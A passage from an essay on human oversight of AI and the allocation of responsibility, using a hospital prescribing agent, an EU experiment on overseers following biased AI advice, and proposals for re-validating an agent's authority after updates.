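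| Repair | Dangerous mistakes reaching patients per shift | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | |
| More ability | 1.2 | A new display and two more hours of a doctor's time |
| More authority | 6.3 | Staff write orders by hand while the agent is paused |
| Less automation | 4.2 | Staff write 200 orders by hand every shift |
| Less responsibility, with no other change | 8.4 | The hospital answers for more of the harm |
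| Less responsibility, with checks on the 40 riskiest | 4.8 | Nobody checks the other 200, and the hospital answers for them |

Increasing the doctor's ability works best here because her main problem is a lack of time, and because we assumed for these figures that a display can cut a proper check to one minute. If it couldn't, she would need 12 hours again and the hospital would do better to use the agent less. The pause button is easy to add and would be worth combining with most of the other repairs.

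Removing her responsibility is the quickest way to satisfy the rule on paper, but it helps patients only if somebody then changes the work.

### Whether overseers can do the job

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in 2025, tested human oversight of AI in hiring and lending, which the AI Act treats as high-risk. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

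These professionals were already free to reject the advice, so an override button would not have helped. Part of the problem may have been ability, since discrimination is hard to detect when seeing one applicant at a time. Another part may have been how much authority they had in practice. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override an AI.

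A pause button that works too slowly to help her patients could still make the doctor feel more responsible. Useless options may have had a similar effect on the drone supervisors in the study by Faas and colleagues.

Whether applying the rule improves outcomes remains unclear. The Aachen researchers' small test of a car that assessed its driver's readiness was inconclusive. The redesigned MCAS followed the rule more closely than the original did, but Boeing and the FAA made several changes at once, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of consistency.

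Chirgwin (2026), in *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems*, proposes a Human Authority Index, which would score a workplace on how clear people's decisions are, whether they can sustain the mental effort, and whether they feel safe to intervene. To illustrate the index, Chirgwin made up a control room for driverless mining trucks, where a redesign cuts the number of alarm categories from 11 to four and near-miss reports rise by 34%. The 34% rise is therefore not evidence for the consistency rule, and Chirgwin leaves testing the index to future research.

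A hospital group could run a better test by randomly choosing which wards receive the repairs, while every ward uses the same agent. It would have to count the mistakes that reach patients, not just ask doctors whether they feel in control.

### Three objections

The rule does not excuse people who make themselves unable to carry out their duties, such as drunk drivers. This addresses critics who may worry that a doctor could escape her duties by never learning how the agent works and then pleading that she lacked the ability to check it. Flemisch and colleagues support this view with the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who consider the process that led to an action as well as the alternatives available at the last moment.

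The table also makes it harder for a duty to disappear, because somebody has to answer for every function. If the doctor is no longer responsible for 200 of the proposals, the hospital has to name someone who is. She can still be responsible for telling the hospital that she has too little time, because she is able to do that. This is fair only if someone at the hospital has the power to act on her warning. Otherwise, her manager could ignore her warnings and still blame her when she doesn't give one.

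The rule also limits the responsibility of developers, who might otherwise bear all of it even though they don't control how customers use their products. The developer of the prescribing agent did not decide that one doctor would check 240 proposals in two hours. The developer should answer for the agent's known weaknesses, its updates and whether it has a pause function, while the hospital should answer for staffing and training. The AI Act divides responsibilities between providers and deployers in much the same way.

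"The developer" is also too vague an answer, since it may be a company with thousands of employees. An engineer there can be in the same position as the doctor, responsible for a risk without the time or money to reduce it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses this by requiring the companies that sign it to assign responsibility for the most serious risks and to give the people responsible suitable staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists the four kinds of responsibility they must assign: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance.

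Some harm will remain that neither the developer nor the hospital could have prevented. Under the rule, nobody deserves blame for it, so patients would need compensation that doesn't depend on fault.

The most practical objection is that a correct table could be wrong within months, because an AI's abilities change after release and people change as well. A developer may update the agent, or it may become less accurate because the patients or the laboratory's methods have changed. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention drivers who speed when a car helps them steer, and the doctor's skill at choosing doses may fade.

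The hospital can respond by making the agent's authority temporary. After each significant update, the agent would go on making proposals, but the hospital would send none of them to the pharmacy until doctors had checked a sample. If the agent makes no dangerous mistakes in *n* randomly chosen cases, doctors can be about 95% confident that its true rate of such mistakes is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% would therefore take about 300 cases without a dangerous mistake, or 15 hours of doctors' time at three minutes per case. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take 3,000 cases and 150 hours, which a hospital could hardly spare after every update.

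Gradual changes are harder to handle because they happen without an update to signal them. The hospital would have to keep checking a small sample every week and reduce the agent's authority if mistakes became more common. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also recommend statistical methods that detect when new data no longer resemble the data the AI learned from. The AI Act has a weakness here, because most older systems have to meet its requirements only after a significant change in their design. An agent whose design stays the same while the hospital around it changes could remain exempt.

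Improving the agent would also cause a problem. If its mistakes fell from 12 per shift to one a month, the doctor would have to stay alert through thousands of correct proposals to catch the one mistake, much like the operators Bainbridge described. Her ability to do this would shrink as the agent improved, so the hospital would have to reduce her responsibility again.
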